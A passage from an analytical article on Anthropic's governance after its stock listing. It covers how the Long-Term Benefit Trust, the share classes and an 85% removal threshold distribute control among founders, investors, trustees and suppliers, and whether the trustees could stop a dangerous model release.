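Under the 85% rule, neither the founders nor the Class A holders can remove the trust alone. Class A holders have at most 49.9% of the vote, which is at least 35.1 points short. The founders have 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. Holders of slightly more than 30% of Class A could therefore block the trust's removal even if the founders supported it.

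The founders are somewhat closer than this suggests because they also own Class A stock. Anthropic had about 18 billion shares after the listing. Amazon, Google and the public benefit fund hold about a third of them as Class N, which leaves at most 12 billion Class A shares. The founders' 1.7 billion would be around 14% of that class and would add another 7 percentage points to their share of the general vote. Under an 85% rule, they would then need about 65% of the remaining Class A votes. If the threshold counts every share entitled to vote, each holder who doesn't vote makes it harder to reach.

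If the rule left out Class F, public investors could remove the trust without the founders' special share, provided that 85% of Class A agreed. By the rough estimate above, the founders' Class A holding would come very close to the 15% needed to block removal, but it would shrink as they gave shares away.

Fried and Reiter explain the kill switch by pointing to Ben & Jerry's, where the directors "couldn't easily be removed", as Fried told Fortune (2026). Investors might well refuse to entrust hundreds of billions of dollars to people who are so hard to remove, but trustees who know about the switch may be more cautious about provoking anyone.

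How cautious the trustees are depends on who would have to oppose them for the kill switch to be used. If the Class F votes count, trustees who annoy only public investors are safe as long as the founders support them. Annoying the founders is more dangerous, because they already have most of the votes needed. The kill switch would therefore protect investors mainly from decisions the founders also dislike.

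### When the founders disagree or leave

Class F's protection of the trust depends on the founders agreeing. Lichtenberg reports that if a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This avoids deadlock but lets the other shareholders decide.

Suppose that 88% of Class A votes to remove the trust and the founders are evenly divided. Under the tie rule, the Class F votes would also split 88 to 12, so the motion would get 88% of the total vote, enough to pass an 85% rule. If most of the founders opposed the motion, it would fail by a wide margin. This example assumes that the tie rule applies to a vote on the trust, as it does to almost everything else that stockholders decide.

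Class F ends when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, since it would still elect most of the board and nobody would control the general vote. Its board majority would be more useful then, but the trust would also have lost its best defence. Class A would have the whole general vote, so large fund managers could try to assemble a supermajority without the founders' consent. Under an 85% rule, any group with more than 15% of the vote could still block them.

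Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's directors will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders could then replace only some of the directors each year. American companies used to adopt such boards to slow hostile takeovers, though most large ones have since moved to annual elections. This structure would add only a little protection at Anthropic, because Class A holders would elect just three of the seven directors anyway.

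Anthropic also considered what would happen if someone who didn't share its mission acquired the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, but a hostile holder could choose directors who interpret them very loosely. The provisions would therefore probably protect the mission less than keeping the share with a holder who supports it. Anthropic said it planned for such events to keep long-term flexibility if circumstances change.

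### Could the trustees stop a dangerous release?

Popular AI reports that Anthropic's registration statement expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, so the trustees have to work through the directors they elect. OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, can halt the release of a model itself.

Suppose the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release and the founders disagreed. The trustees would first have to hear about the model in time. They could then advise the board and, if their own directors would not listen, replace those directors. Four new directors could outvote the rest of the board and dismiss the chief executive. The founders could try to use the kill switch in response, but collecting the votes would probably take longer than replacing four directors.

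Anthropic's safeguards are weaker at the start of that sequence. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to require managers to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a powerful model. The board does have a safety and risk committee, on which Narasimhan and Liddell sat at the time of the filing. If managers decide to release a model and the committee does not object, the trustees may learn of the danger only after the release.

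The trust might also lose if it used its power. OpenAI's directors had undisputed legal power in November 2023 and lost within five days because the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's researchers could also leave, and many will have stock that gains value if the company grows. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, they have a lawful way to do what OpenAI's staff achieved with a letter. Having an agreed procedure might make a crisis less destructive, but the trustees would also know in advance that they could lose.

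Some of the rules that usually support independent oversight don't apply to Anthropic. Nasdaq treats it as a "controlled company" because the trust chooses most of its board, and controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, therefore sits on that committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. As far as Zinner reports, the committee cannot refuse the appointment, but the notice gives Amodei time to object to a candidate.

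### How much pressure can capital exert?

The trust evidently did not stop investors from putting nearly $120 billion into a company whose directors they cannot choose. The public offering raised about $81 billion, and suppliers and other technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately, all of it Class N. The rest came from extra shares that the underwriters sold. Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83.

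It is harder to say whether investors paid less because of the trust. There is no identical company without a trust to compare Anthropic with, and the founders' votes would also have affected the price. Investors who paid full price might have thought the trust was good for the business, or that it would never do anything.

Anthropic has little need to please investors in the near future. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion, and the listing added about $117 billion after costs. That is more than three times the roughly $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments that fall due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Trustees now have less reason than at almost any earlier time to fear that a strict decision would lose the company its next funding round.

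This could change, because Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. If revenue fell short, the company would have to raise more money or persuade suppliers to wait. A safety decision that delayed an important model could cause the shortfall. In Aghion and Bolton's theory, investors have the most leverage in this situation, since they could demand changes to the trust in return for the money.

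Suppliers can put more pressure on Anthropic than their shares alone would allow. Google's agreement still offered Anthropic another $10 billion after the listing, subject to conditions. AMD, the chip maker, will provide up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic installs its chips, and Broadcom supplies equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. Any of them could make a delay expensive without a vote. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to press the company.

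Some of the pressure comes from Anthropic's own strategy. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its registration statement that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research. He expects Anthropic to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Trustees who wanted to slow that research would therefore be asking the company to abandon something it has described as essential to its survival. The founders could reply that Anthropic would do nothing for safety if it were in third place.

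### A right that nobody has tested

The trust's right to elect directors grew while investors put in more than $250 billion, and the listing did not reduce it. If investors had found the right intolerable, they would probably have had it removed during a funding round, when their bargaining power was greatest. The right has survived better than Reuters' 15% limit, which Reuters' trustees waived when a buyer offered enough.

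However, nobody had made Anthropic's trustees such an offer. Accounts of the listing don't describe them removing a director, choosing one the founders opposed or holding out against investors. Boards often settle disagreements in private, so some may have gone unreported. But the directors the trust has chosen so far, including a drug company's chief executive and the co-founder of Netflix, are people ordinary investors would also welcome on a board.

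The trust's membership has also changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in late October, when the fifth seat was empty. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the original five who remained. The other three on the list were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined in October.

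Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four have experience of large institutions and public crises, which would help in a confrontation, and Bernanke would be hard to dismiss as naive about markets. None is mainly an AI safety researcher, as Christiano was, so they may rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which their colleagues can renew without limit. Investors cannot ordinarily vote out an uncooperative trustee, but a majority of the trustees could decline to reappoint one. The trust's willingness to act therefore depends on a handful of people and the successors they choose. Frazier called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make the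 trust less independent.
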